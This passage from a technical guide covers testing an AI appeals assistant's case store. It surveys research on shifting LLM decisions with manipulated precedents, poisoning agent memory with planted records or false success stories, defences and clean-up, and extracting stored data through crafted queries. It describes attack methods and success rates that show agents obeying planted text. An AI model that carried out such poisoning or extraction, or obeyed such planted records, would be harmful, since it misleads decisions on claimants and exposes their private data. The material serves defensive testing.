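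Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement of how past cases influence a model in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote 65 requests for refunds, repairs and the like under nine real policies, choosing requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then showed the model three near-copies of each request as past cases, and changed either the recorded outcomes or the facts.

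Changing the outcomes of all three past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In a separate run, adding an instruction that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded outcomes, with effects of 11.0 to 28.2 points. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the other three, including Claude Opus 5.5, with the same past cases. With a second set of past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from the recorded outcomes.

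The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When those cases carried no outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved requests less often beside strong claims than beside weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. One request sought a refund for a holiday flat where the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek called this a minor inconvenience and denied the refund in all six trials when the past cases were stays with no water at all, but approved it in all six when they were feeble complaints.

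Bringing only strong cases may make later approvals less likely. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests when shown no past cases, but only 40.0% when shown three strong claims that had been approved. Yao and colleagues do not report an interval for that comparison, so it is suggestive at best. The approval rate was highest, at 76.7%, when the model was shown weak claims recorded as approved. In the appeals assistant, such records would come from officers who were generous or mistaken, so testers should look for them even if they suspect nobody.

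Near-copies are a severe test, since few agencies will hold three past appeals that differ from a new one in only a few details. Yao and colleagues therefore also let a keyword search choose the cases from a store. Flipping the stored outcomes moved DeepSeek's decisions by 24.9 points, or by 15.6 when the store held no near-copies of the request. Both figures come from requests picked because they were close calls, so the average effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary caseload, where the rules settle many cases clearly.

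In this experiment, the researchers changed outcomes directly, which a claimant cannot do. They also point out that wrong outcomes can build up without an attacker. Their figures show how sensitive a model is to its precedents, but not how much of that sensitivity a claimant could exploit.

### Retrieved doctrine in human rights cases

Courts also rely on past cases indirectly, through guides that summarise them. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested whether such material brings a model's decisions closer to those of the European Court of Human Rights. They gave seven models the Court's own short summary of the facts in each of 13 recent cases on freedom of assembly, and asked them to decide whether the state had violated the right and explain why.

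The experiment had six treatments, which differed in what the model received besides the facts. The retrieved material came from the Court's guide to its case law on this right.

| Added material | Share of correct outcomes, all models |
|---|---|
| None | 72.9% |
| An outline of the Court's four-stage legal test | 2.0 points higher, not significant |
| Passages retrieved by similarity | 7.3 points higher |
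| Material retrieved from a map of linked legal concepts | 14.3 points higher |
| Passages and map material, side by side | 17.2 points higher |
| Both, merged by GPT-5 into a plan for the analysis | 22.7 points higher |

Adding passages from the guide made one of the stronger models worse, even though the guide was authoritative and nobody had tampered with it. This result matters for red teaming, but it isn't visible in the averages. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 got about 11 of the 13 cases right with no added material and about seven with passages retrieved by similarity. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% with the same kind of retrieval.

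The sample is only thirteen cases about one right, so a single case changes any one model's result by almost eight percentage points. Five of the seven models may also have seen the rulings in training. The other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, finished training before the Court decided the cases, and both improved with retrieval, so memorized rulings cannot explain the whole effect.

Engel and colleagues expect lawyers to draft submissions that trigger a favourable assessment, and propose using legal doctrine to contain this. Their experiment does not test that proposal, because every model received a neutral summary from the Court's registry and material from an official guide, and no party tried to influence either. Retrieved doctrine shifted outcomes, usually towards the right answer in these cases, but a model might follow a skewed selection of material just as closely.

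There is therefore little direct evidence about an adversary who manipulates precedents by permitted means. Dutz and colleagues prove results about an abstract court but don't test a working system, the moderation and human rights studies measure accuracy on honest material, and Yao and colleagues alter records in a way that no ordinary filer could. An agency that wants to know how vulnerable its own system is will have to measure that itself.

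### Removing, reweighting and relabelling stored cases

The same designs suggest how to do so. Testers need a copy of the store and a set of test appeals that are not in it. They run the test appeals once with the full store and again after changing it, leaving the model, the instructions and the written guidance alone. For a group of stored cases C, the effect of removing it from the store D is

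Δ(C) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ d(x_i; D) ≠ d(x_i; D \ C) ]

where N is the number of test appeals and d(x_i; D) is the recommendation on appeal x_i. The result is the share of recommendations that change. When a case disappears, the retriever fills its place with the next most similar one. The measure therefore shows how much the system depends on C in particular, which is less than how much it depends on having precedents at all.

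For precedent gaming, the most informative group of cases to remove is everything that one representative or organisation has brought. Suppose the agency's store holds 12,000 appeals, 300 of them from one law firm, and testers have 500 test appeals. Removing the firm's cases changes 30 recommendations, while removing 300 other appeals, chosen at random from the same benefits and years, changes nine on average. The firm's cases therefore change about 21 more recommendations than their number alone would explain, or 4.2% of the test appeals.

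Testers should also record the direction of each change. If 26 of the 30 recommendations go from "allow" to "dismiss" when testers remove the firm's cases, those cases had been helping claimants. This does not show that anyone planned the effect. A charity that takes on difficult cases about one illness would produce a similar pattern, and its cases might have corrected a mistaken practice.

Removing cases one at a time is not enough, because a set of cases can achieve what none of them achieves alone, as in the examples from Dutz and colleagues. The same can happen in a vote. If four of five retrieved cases favour allowing an appeal, deleting any one of them may not change the result, but deleting all four does change it.

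Testers can reweight past cases to check whether decisions depend on the number of repeated filings. In a voting system, they can count all cases from one filer as a single vote, or merge near-identical cases, and see which decisions change. A language model assigns no explicit votes, so testers can instead limit how many of the five retrieved appeals come from the same filer. If many recommendations change under this limit, the system has been treating repeated filings as independent support.

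Relabelling shows how much the recorded outcomes of past appeals affect the model's decisions. Testers flip the outcomes of the retrieved appeals, as Yao and colleagues did, and then run the same appeals with no outcomes shown. The second run is needed because a model that ignores outcomes may still react to the facts. Since filers cannot change outcomes, an agency should treat the result as a measure of sensitivity, separate from any attack success rate. The result is also a good estimate of the harm from honest mistakes, such as failing to update the store after a tribunal overturns a decision.

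A test of whether the selection of appeals alone can shift recommendations would leave every outcome unchanged. Testers take a pool of closed appeals that are not in the store. One person chooses a fixed number of them to shift later recommendations, and a program draws the same number at random. Testers add each set to a separate copy of the store and compare the recommendations on later appeals that the chooser has not seen. The number should be one that a real representative could file in about a year. The chooser still has an advantage over a real representative, who has to predict the outcomes that the chooser already knows.

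### Finding the few cases that carry many decisions

An agency can check whether a few stored cases dominate the retriever's results without running the language model. With 500 test appeals and five cases retrieved for each, the retriever makes 2,500 selections. If 20 stored cases account for 500 of those selections, fewer than 0.2% of the 12,000 cases supply a fifth of the precedents given to the model. Those 20 cases deserve careful human review, whoever brought them.

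A case can be retrieved often without influencing any decision, because it may always agree with the other four. Testers should therefore remove the most frequently retrieved cases and rerun the appeals in which they appeared. They should also check sparse areas, where a case may appear in only three test appeals but determine the outcome of all three. An average over the whole caseload would hide such a case, so testers should break down results by type of benefit and condition.

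Many of the changes will occur in close cases, which may have no right answer to compare with. When three people judged 40 of Yao and colleagues' requests from the written policies, they concluded that the policy did not directly settle 35 of them. For such appeals, the agency can measure how often the recommendation changes, but it has to decide as a matter of policy how much influence past cases should have. Where the written rules do settle the answer, testers can count a recommendation that changes with the mix of precedents as an error.

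All the tests on groups of filers require a record of who brought each appeal, which a case summary may omit. The agency should store this information with each case, along with the date and any later correction, but keep it out of the text given to the model so that a representative's name cannot affect a recommendation. The agency should also count the appeals that each representative withdraws before a decision. Those appeals never become precedents, so a test of the stored cases alone cannot show how their absence has shaped the collection.

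## Testing for planted records in a system's memory of past cases

A store of past cases can also contain a case that never happened, or a real case with a false account of why it succeeded. When a similar case arrives, the retriever may return that record and the model may follow it as an example. Such a record shows how someone supposedly decided, whereas a false guidance note states a rule.

Most of the evidence comes from AI agents with a long-term memory, a store of facts, notes and past tasks that the agent fills in one session and searches in later ones. None of the experiments below involved a court or a benefits office, but the appeals assistant has a similar design because it also stores past cases and retrieves them later.

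### How one record reaches later cases

A planted record can affect later decisions in up to five steps:

1. Exposure: the system reads text that the attacker controls, such as an uploaded letter.
2. Writing: the system stores the text, or a summary or conclusion drawn from it.
3. Retrieval: the retriever returns the stored record for a later case.
4. Imitation: the model copies the record's approach or outcome.
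5. Re-storage: the system stores the new case, which then supports the same approach or outcome.

An attacker who can edit the store directly does not need the exposure step. Re-storage happens only in systems that save their own results. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, write it as

M ← M ∪ {(q, R_q)}

where M is the store, q is the new task and R_q is the record of how the agent handled it. The agent they studied adds this pair whenever it judges the task successful. If a bad example leads to a result that looks like a success, the store gains another bad example.

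Once the system has written the record, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more, because other people's ordinary cases can retrieve it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker adds a payment instruction, valid only until 30 June, to a supplier's document. The agent stores the payment details in May but drops the expiry date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. A summary of an appeal could mislead in the same way if it left out that an award covered only a stay in hospital.

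### What access the attacker needs

The early attacks differ mainly in how the attacker gets a record into the store. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could insert records directly and inspect the model that computes the embeddings. The attack also needed a trigger, a particular wording in the later request. The researchers tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, with less than 0.1% of each store poisoned. When the trigger was present, the retriever returned planted records 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded from start to finish 63% of the time. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, so a buyer should check which figure a supplier quotes.

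Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%, so an accuracy test on ordinary cases would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the memory store. The attacker sends requests as an ordinary user, and the agent stores records of how it handled them. Those records later mislead the agent when another user makes a similar request. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, ran MINJA against a health-records agent with newer models. On one set of patient records and with no defence, the attack succeeded in 90.7% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 62.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

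*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) calls both kinds of attacker impractical because they need access to either the store or the agent itself. For a personal assistant, that means having the owner's login details. The objection is weaker for a decision system, where every claimant's appeal passes through the same assistant and ends up in the same store. Like a claimant, MINJA's attacker reaches the store through the assistant, although a claimant cannot adjust the next attempt as quickly. AgentPoison's attacker is closer to a dishonest supplier or an employee who can edit the records.

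Torres and colleagues tested an attacker who could only send emails and calendar invitations. Across five memory agents and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. ExpeL, the only one that stores past action plans instead of facts, had the lowest rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. They think this is because ExpeL treats memories as examples rather than authoritative facts. This is mildly reassuring for systems that rely on precedents, but ExpeL also obeyed an ordinary hidden instruction in 92% of trials, while most of the other agents almost never did.

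### False successes in MemoryGraft

*MemoryGraft* (December 2025) is close to precedent gaming because its planted records describe past tasks that supposedly went well. Srivastava and He gave a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o a document containing code. The agent ran the code, which built a store of 110 records of past tasks. Of these, 100 described sound work, and the other 10 described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check, but were labeled as validated and safe.

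The researchers then sent the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted, though planted records made up only 9% of the store. The agent searched both by keyword and by embedding and combined the results, so a planted record had to rank highly in only one search to be retrieved.

These figures measure retrieval alone. Srivastava and He write that the agent went on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but they did not count how often. Yao and colleagues' experiment with altered outcomes is better evidence of imitation, since it measured changes in a model's decisions. The attacker in *MemoryGraft* supplied all 110 records, so the planted ones were never tested against a store built up from real work. The attack also depends on an agent that runs code it finds in documents, which the appeals assistant has no reason to do.

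### How outside text becomes memory

An attacker who cannot edit the store has to get the system to write the bad record itself. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four channels through which agents write to memory:

- Explicit instruction: the agent finds an instruction to remember something and obeys it.
- Standing policy: the operator has asked the agent to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
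- Compaction: the agent condenses its history when the context fills up or the session ends, and stores the result.
- Experience to procedure: the agent turns a completed task into a set of steps for reuse.

The appeals assistant is closest to compaction, because the closing of a case triggers the summary and the model chooses what goes into it.

Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the operator's prompts, where the rules on what to save are vague and the instructions for summarising treat all sources alike. The other five are in the software. It stores the model's choices without checking them, mixes all sources in one context, and lets outside text affect when compaction happens. It also saves new procedures without inspection,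 and some agents keep refining a bad procedure as long as it runs without errors.

The researchers derived six classes of attack from these weaknesses and built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker controls only outside content, such as a web page or an email. After the first session, a judge model checks whether the bad entry is in memory. The agent then receives a related request in a new session, to test whether the entry changes its behaviour.

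The study's "attack success rate" is the share of attempts in which the agent wrote the bad entry. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of those written entries that changed later behaviour. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour, the figure most buyers would want.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: written × acted on | HERMES: written × acted on |
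|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An instruction to remember something | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Conditional command insertion | An instruction that depends on the user's reply | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A repeated claim that a summary is likely to keep | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
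| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact that seems worth saving | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
| False precedent insertion | A false record of a past success | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task from which the agent learns a bad procedure | Not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

A false precedent changed later behaviour in about one attempt in 27 on OpenClaw and one in four on HERMES, although both used the same model. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES saving information more freely and loading its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary these features one at a time. The appeals assistant resembles HERMES in how it uses memory, because it retrieves past appeals for every case.

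MPBench also doesn't test stores shared by several users. A bad entry in its tests affects one person's agent, whereas a bad record in the agency's store could affect every claimant with a similar condition. For emails, Slack messages and web pages, MPBench puts the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted data. An agent that fetched the same text itself might respond differently.

### Following one planted text through later tasks

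MPBench tests each entry with one follow-up request, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single planted text through up to 60 sessions. It has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that share one memory. Of these, 93 draw all their tasks from one area (office work, travel, banking or Slack), and 31 mix the four areas. The other 31 use the same mixed tasks but begin with about 48 harmless conversations already in memory.

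The attacker adds text once, to one result that the agent reads, and then does nothing more. The aims include sending $10 to a particular account and recommending a particular hotel. The researchers measured what happened at each stage:

- Insertion is the share of runs in which memory holds the planted text after that session, whether exact, reworded or partial.
- Retrieval is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returns any version of it.
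- Persistence means that the system returns an entry written in the original session.
- Propagation means that it returns an entry that picked up the planted text in a later session.
- Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the attacker's aim appears at least once in a later task. A second version gives the share of all later tasks in which it appears.

The table gives the results for tasks from a single area, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model.

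| Memory system | Inserted | Retrieved | Retrievals that included a later copy | Reach by task | Reach by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 40% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 18% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 23% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 22% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 38% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the systems nearly always stored the planted text, so most of the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session but returns short facts extracted from it, which often omit the planted part. Mem0 extracts facts before storing anything and lost the planted text in about 40% of runs. Even when a system returned the planted text, its behaviour often did not change. The attacker's aim appeared in about a quarter of these tasks in four systems and in 14% of them in Mem0.

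These results are for planted text not tuned to a particular memory system. Tuning added about 2 to 31 percentage points to reach by task, depending on the system.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. Every system had lower reach by task in the trajectories that began with earlier conversations than on the same tasks without them, and Letta's reach fell to zero. Memora's was 5% by task but 45% by run. An agency should therefore test with a full memory, because a planted appeal would have to compete with thousands of genuine ones, or with only two or three if the condition is rare.

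### Reach by run and by task

For run j and later task t, let z_jt be 1 if the attacker's aim appears and 0 if it does not. With n runs and N later tasks in total,

reach by run = (1/n) Σ_j 1[Σ_t z_jt ≥ 1]

reach by task = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_t z_jt

Suppose testers carry out 10 runs, each with one planted record followed by 8 appeals, for a total of 80 appeals. The attacker's intended outcome appears in 4 of the runs and in 12 of the appeals. Reach by run is 4/10, or 40%, and reach by task is 12/80, or 15%.

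The same 12 appeals could all fall in 2 runs, which would lower reach by run to 20% and leave reach by task at 15%. An agency can use reach by run to estimate how likely a planted record is to cause any harm, and reach by task to estimate how many claimants it would affect. Reach by run tends to rise with the number of later tasks, because each one is another chance for the attack to work. Memora's 45% comes from trajectories that average 22 sessions, so a supplier who tested only five later cases could report a much lower figure for an equally vulnerable system.

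The attacker's goals in *MemoryDojo* are also easier to recognise than the goal of winning appeals. An agent would hardly ever send $10 to the attacker's account by chance, but the appeals assistant recommends allowing appeals every day. Testers should therefore count only the recommendations that differ from those the assistant makes with a clean store.

### Defences and what they cost

Filters designed to detect hidden instructions give partial protection at best. Dash and colleagues tested four. PromptArmor did best, catching 68% of the attacks in MPBench and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. But it caught only 42.5% of the attacks that contain no obvious instruction, a group that includes false precedents. Another filter, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless texts. Retraining or adapting the filters helped little.

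Operators can check an entry's provenance, the record of where it came from, as well as its wording. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to restore a poisoned store. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. When an instruction was embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it and still spare the good memories, because deleting the memory also destroyed the true information in it. The appeals assistant could easily create such a record by copying one false sentence from an upload into an accurate summary.

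Srivastava and He propose putting a digital signature on each record that the agent creates after a successful task and having the retriever ignore unsigned records. They did not test this defence. It should stop someone from inserting a forged appeal into the database, but it would not help if the assistant summarised a false letter, because the assistant would sign that summary itself.

Reviewing entries before storing them deals with that problem more directly. In a defence by Torres and colleagues, a language model scores each proposed entry on criteria such as its source, whether it contains instructions, and whether it contradicts other memories. A fixed formula then rejects entries with poor scores, and a second model checks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. The strictest version let through 15% of planted entries on three models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. With a further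 check at retrieval, total attack success averaged less than 12% on the three models and 20% on Llama. For the one agent they report in detail, the answer-quality score fell by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is a small loss, but Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence. The scoring would also need changes for an appeals store, because it gives low scores to information from untrusted outsiders, and much of the evidence in an appeal comes from a claimant with an interest in the result. The scoring could exclude many honest cases if it is strict, or admit false ones if it is lenient.

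Repair methods try to undo the damage after a bad record enters the store. Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and looks for records that respond abnormally. It lowers the weight of those records in retrieval over repeated cycles instead of deleting them. Against MINJA on the health-records agent with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut attack success from 90.7% to 1.6% and raised accuracy on ordinary requests from 69.5% to 77.0%. Another defence, A-MemGuard, cut attack success to 14.4% but lowered accuracy to 58.3%.

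On a question-answering agent, DREAM's accuracy was 61.2% with the best settings and 32.4% when it reduced the weight of suspect records too aggressively. Before using such a method, an agency should check which genuine appeals lose weight, since the decision on a claimant with an unusual condition may depend on one or two of them.

### Checking that the clean-up worked

A model may still be able to read a planted record after it has been deleted from the administrator's screen. Eric's blog post *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination", 2026) shows this with a test refund policy. A false version changed the refund period from 30 days to 180. After Eric revoked it without rebuilding the search index, all five test queries still retrieved it. Rebuilding the index removed it. The experiment is tiny, but any system that keeps a separate index can fail in the same way.

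*When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study of five dedicated memory systems, none of which enforced the withdrawal of a record in every case. Two could return both the withdrawn record and its replacement, and ranked the withdrawn one first, though one did this only when the researchers overrode its default filter.

Copies can also survive in other forms. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversational turns, and deleting an original message did not delete the memories drawn from it. The paper also found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Testers should distinguish copies the retriever can return, which can still affect decisions, from copies in backups and logs, which matter mainly for confidentiality or if someone restores them.

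*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if the system also removes everything derived from the deleted message. That requires a record of which memories were derived from which. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that systems that condense many memories into one summary may already have destroyed this information. Removing everything derived from a bad record can also remove valid conclusions. If an appeal succeeded on two grounds, each sufficient on its own, and only one was false, the outcome still stands. In experiments on such cases in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), a model noted only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. The notes covered about half of all derived memories but 95% to 100% of those that had become wrong.

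*MemSecBench* has the most useful published design for testing clean-up. It covers 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. The researchers then asked the agent to clean up each poisoned memory, using a neutral request that did not identify the bad entry. A repair succeeded only if the bad content was gone or neutralised and every required good memory remained. A judge model checked this by comparing the stored memory before and after the clean-up, not by relying on the agent's own report. Repair succeeded in 56.1% of poisoned cases. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points, but attack success by no more than 16.1. A buyer who compares memory systems only on resistance to attack could therefore miss the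 larger difference in repair rates.

For the appeals assistant, testers can save a copy of the store at each stage and run the same 80 test appeals against every copy, without storing the results. Suppose the planted record changes 12 recommendations, 5 still differ from the clean run after staff delete it, and 2 still differ after they rebuild the index. Those 2 differences may come from other appeals that the assistant decided and stored while the planted record was in place. Testers should also check that a list of genuine records is still in the store after each stage, because emptying the store would remove the planted record too.

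Those later appeals are the hardest part of the damage to find. *MemoryDojo* detects propagation by looking for versions of the planted text, but the record of an appeal wrongly allowed because of a false precedent may contain none of it. That record can describe the claimant accurately and differ from a sound one only in the outcome. An officer therefore has to use the retrieval log to find and reconsider every decision for which the assistant retrieved the planted record.

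## Testing for extraction of stored information

In an extraction attack, the attacker asks questions and learns stored information from the answers. They usually add nothing to the stored records and do not want to change a decision. An appeals officer, or someone with an officer's password, can copy out the past appeals used to write the system's drafts even when every draft is correct. Comparing recommendations with and without an attack would therefore find nothing wrong. Testers have to check what each answer discloses and whether the person who received it was entitled to know it.

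### Presence, known records and unknown content

An attacker may want to find out whether a document is in the knowledge base, learn what a known record contains, or extract as much unknown content as possible. For example, an employer might want to know whether a job applicant has ever appealed over a disability benefit. A relative who already knows about an appeal might want the diagnosis in it. A rival supplier might want to copy the whole collection of past appeals.

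Of the 16 extraction studies in the survey by Xu and colleagues, six test whether a document is stored, four target selected records, and six try to recover unknown content. Each aim needs its own measure. A test for whether a document is stored needs both stored and absent documents. A test on a selected record needs a list of the facts that should stay secret, and a test for recovering unknown content needs a count of what was recovered across the whole store.

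Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that few state explicitly which form of leakage they address. The review also covers leaks of what users type. An officer's question may contain a claimant's name and illness, so if the appeals assistant stores questions, the threat model should list those questions as well as the appeals.

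### The membership game

In the membership game that Arzanipour and colleagues define, the attacker must guess whether the system holds a document, d*, but has to send a single query before seeing it, so they cannot write a question about it. A real attacker generally has the candidate document from the start. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attacker who asks several natural questions that the system could probably answer only if it held the document, then combines the results. A system that does well in the one-query game could still do badly against this attacker. Testers should therefore let the attacker read the candidate document first and ask as many questions as the role under test allows.

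For the appeals assistant, testers can invent 200 appeals and load 100 of them, chosen at random, into a test copy of the store. Without random selection, the stored appeals might all date from 2025 and the absent ones from 2026, and an attacker could score well by recognising the year.

The same technique can protect people. Xu and colleagues describe S-RAG, a method for checking from outside whether a system has taken in someone's personal data. An agency could run such a check after deleting a claimant's records.

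### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the attacker flags 70 of the 100 stored appeals and 40 of the 100 absent ones as present. The attacker is right about 70 stored and 60 absent appeals, so their accuracy is 130/200, or 65%. Their advantage, the difference between the two flag rates, is 30 percentage points.

The test has equal numbers of stored and absent documents, but an employer who checks every job applicant would face a very different mix. If one applicant in 100 has a stored appeal, then among 10,000 applicants the employer would flag 70 of the 100 who have one and 3,960 of the 9,900 who do not. Only 70 of the 4,030 flags, or about 1.7%, would be correct.

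A less accurate attack can be more dangerous. Suppose another attacker flags only 20% of stored appeals but just 0.1% of absent ones. Their accuracy on the balanced test is about 60%, but among the same 10,000 candidates they would flag about 30, 20 of them correctly. Testers should therefore report how many stored documents the attacker finds at a low rate of false flags, such as 1% or 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of absent documents, because an attacker with a 0.1% false-flag rate will usually flag none of 100 absent documents.

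The attacker's earlier suspicions matter too. If a neighbour has already given the employer good reason to put the chance that a particular applicant appealed at one in two, a flag from the first attacker raises that chance to 70/110, or 64%.

### What a noisy retriever can guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a system's output. Let X and X′ be two knowledge bases that differ in one document. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

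Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing the document changes the probabilities by only a small factor, and δ allows for a small chance of a larger change.

To get this protection, Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding random noise to each document's similarity score and returning the k documents with the highest noisy scores. They argue that the generator cannot leak more about a document than the retriever has already leaked, and conclude that the attacker's advantage is at most δ.

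That conclusion does not follow from their definition. Let p₁ be the chance that the attacker answers "stored" when the document is stored, and p₀ the chance when it is absent. The definition gives p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₀ + δ, so

p₁ − p₀ ≤ (e^ε − 1)p₀ + δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the paper's bound would be 0.001, but this one is about 0.65. Applying the definition in both directions lowers this bound to (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or about 0.25, which is still roughly 250 times the paper's bound and not far below the advantage of 0.30 in the worked example.

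The noisy retriever has a more basic problem, because it returns documents word for word. It can return d* only if d* is in the store. Let S be the set of outputs that include d*. Without d* in the store, the probability of S is zero, and the definition becomes

Pr[the retriever returns d*] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ

If a close question brings up a stored appeal 90% of the time, δ has to be at least 0.9, which makes the guarantee worthless. Adding more noise to the ranking would lower the 90%, but only by making the retriever return less relevant cases. Even choosing at random would not make δ negligible while the retriever returns exact copies. If it always returns five of 12,000 appeals, at least one appeal must have a probability of 5/12,000 or more of being returned, so δ cannot be below about 0.0004.

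The answer might still not reveal which documents the model received, but that protection would have to come from how the model generates the answer, which the argument about the retriever does not address. A buyer who is offered "differentially private retrieval" should ask which output the guarantee covers, what ε and δ are, and how many queries those values cover. By the simplest accounting, 200 queries with ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 20, which guarantees almost no privacy.

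Xu and colleagues list other designs that apply the noise elsewhere. Some add it while the model generates text. Another, DP-SynRAG, creates an artificial collection once and reuses it, so later queries use up no more of the privacy budget. Such methods fit poorly with decision by precedent, because a guarantee that no single record has much effect on the output also limits what the system can learn from the only past appeal about a rare illness.

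### The first extraction studies

Two studies from February 2024 showed that retrieval systems can leak stored text. One of them, *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2024), found that attackers could extract private text from the retrieval database, but also that adding retrieval could reduce leaks of the model's training data.

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) applied the attack to products in use. The attack succeeded on 25 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT to which users had added their own instructions and files. These GPTs covered five areas, including medicine and finance. OpenAI's low daily usage limit restricted the researchers to 100 questions when they collected responses.

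Most attacks since then have used the same two-part query structure. One part steers the retriever towards a topic, and the other instructs the model to reproduce the retrieved text. An attack can fail at either retrieval or reproduction.

### How much depends on the model

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) re-ran six attacks under the same conditions, with 200 queries each. They used four collections of scientific, medical, financial and corporate text, and tested six models in depth and eight more on one collection. Their main score compares the number of different passages leaked with the number that would have leaked if each of the 200 queries had exposed a full set of new passages.

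The table gives this score for the corporate collection, which consists of emails from the US energy company Enron. It covers the two 2024 attacks described above, as well as RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG, which adapt each query to earlier answers. The original questions for *Follow My Instruction* were not public, so the researchers had a model write new ones.

| Model | *The Good and The Bad* | *Follow My Instruction* | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG |
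|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 72.3% | 69.4% | 44.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.5% | 36.8% | 3.3% | 83.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10.4% | 35.4% | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5% | 43.9% | 65.3% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 38.8% | 64.4% | 6.8% |

A supplier that tested DeepSeek-V3 with only the first attack could report almost no leakage, yet RAG-Thief extracted 64% from the same model. The best attack on each model reached at least 64%. Testers therefore need several kinds of attack and should report the highest leakage as well as the average.

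The differences arose mostly in the second part of the attack. The queries from *The Good and The Bad* retrieved a similar range of emails whichever model was used, but 88.5% of the queries made Gemini-3-flash leak, compared with only 0.5% for Qwen-3-235B. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of queries that trigger a leak, multiplied by the range of passages retrieved, comes close to the overall score. For Gemini-3-flash, the product is 88.5% × 87.4%, or 77%, and the measured score was 72%. Testers who record both factors can tell whether a low score comes from the model or the retriever, and so whether changing the model could raise it.

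Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). The association is moderate and comes from a small number of models, most of which have since been replaced, but it is a reason to repeat extraction tests after an upgrade. A rewriter, which rephrases the user's question before the search, gave even poor attack queries wide coverage. A summariser between the retriever and the model reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful to the sources.

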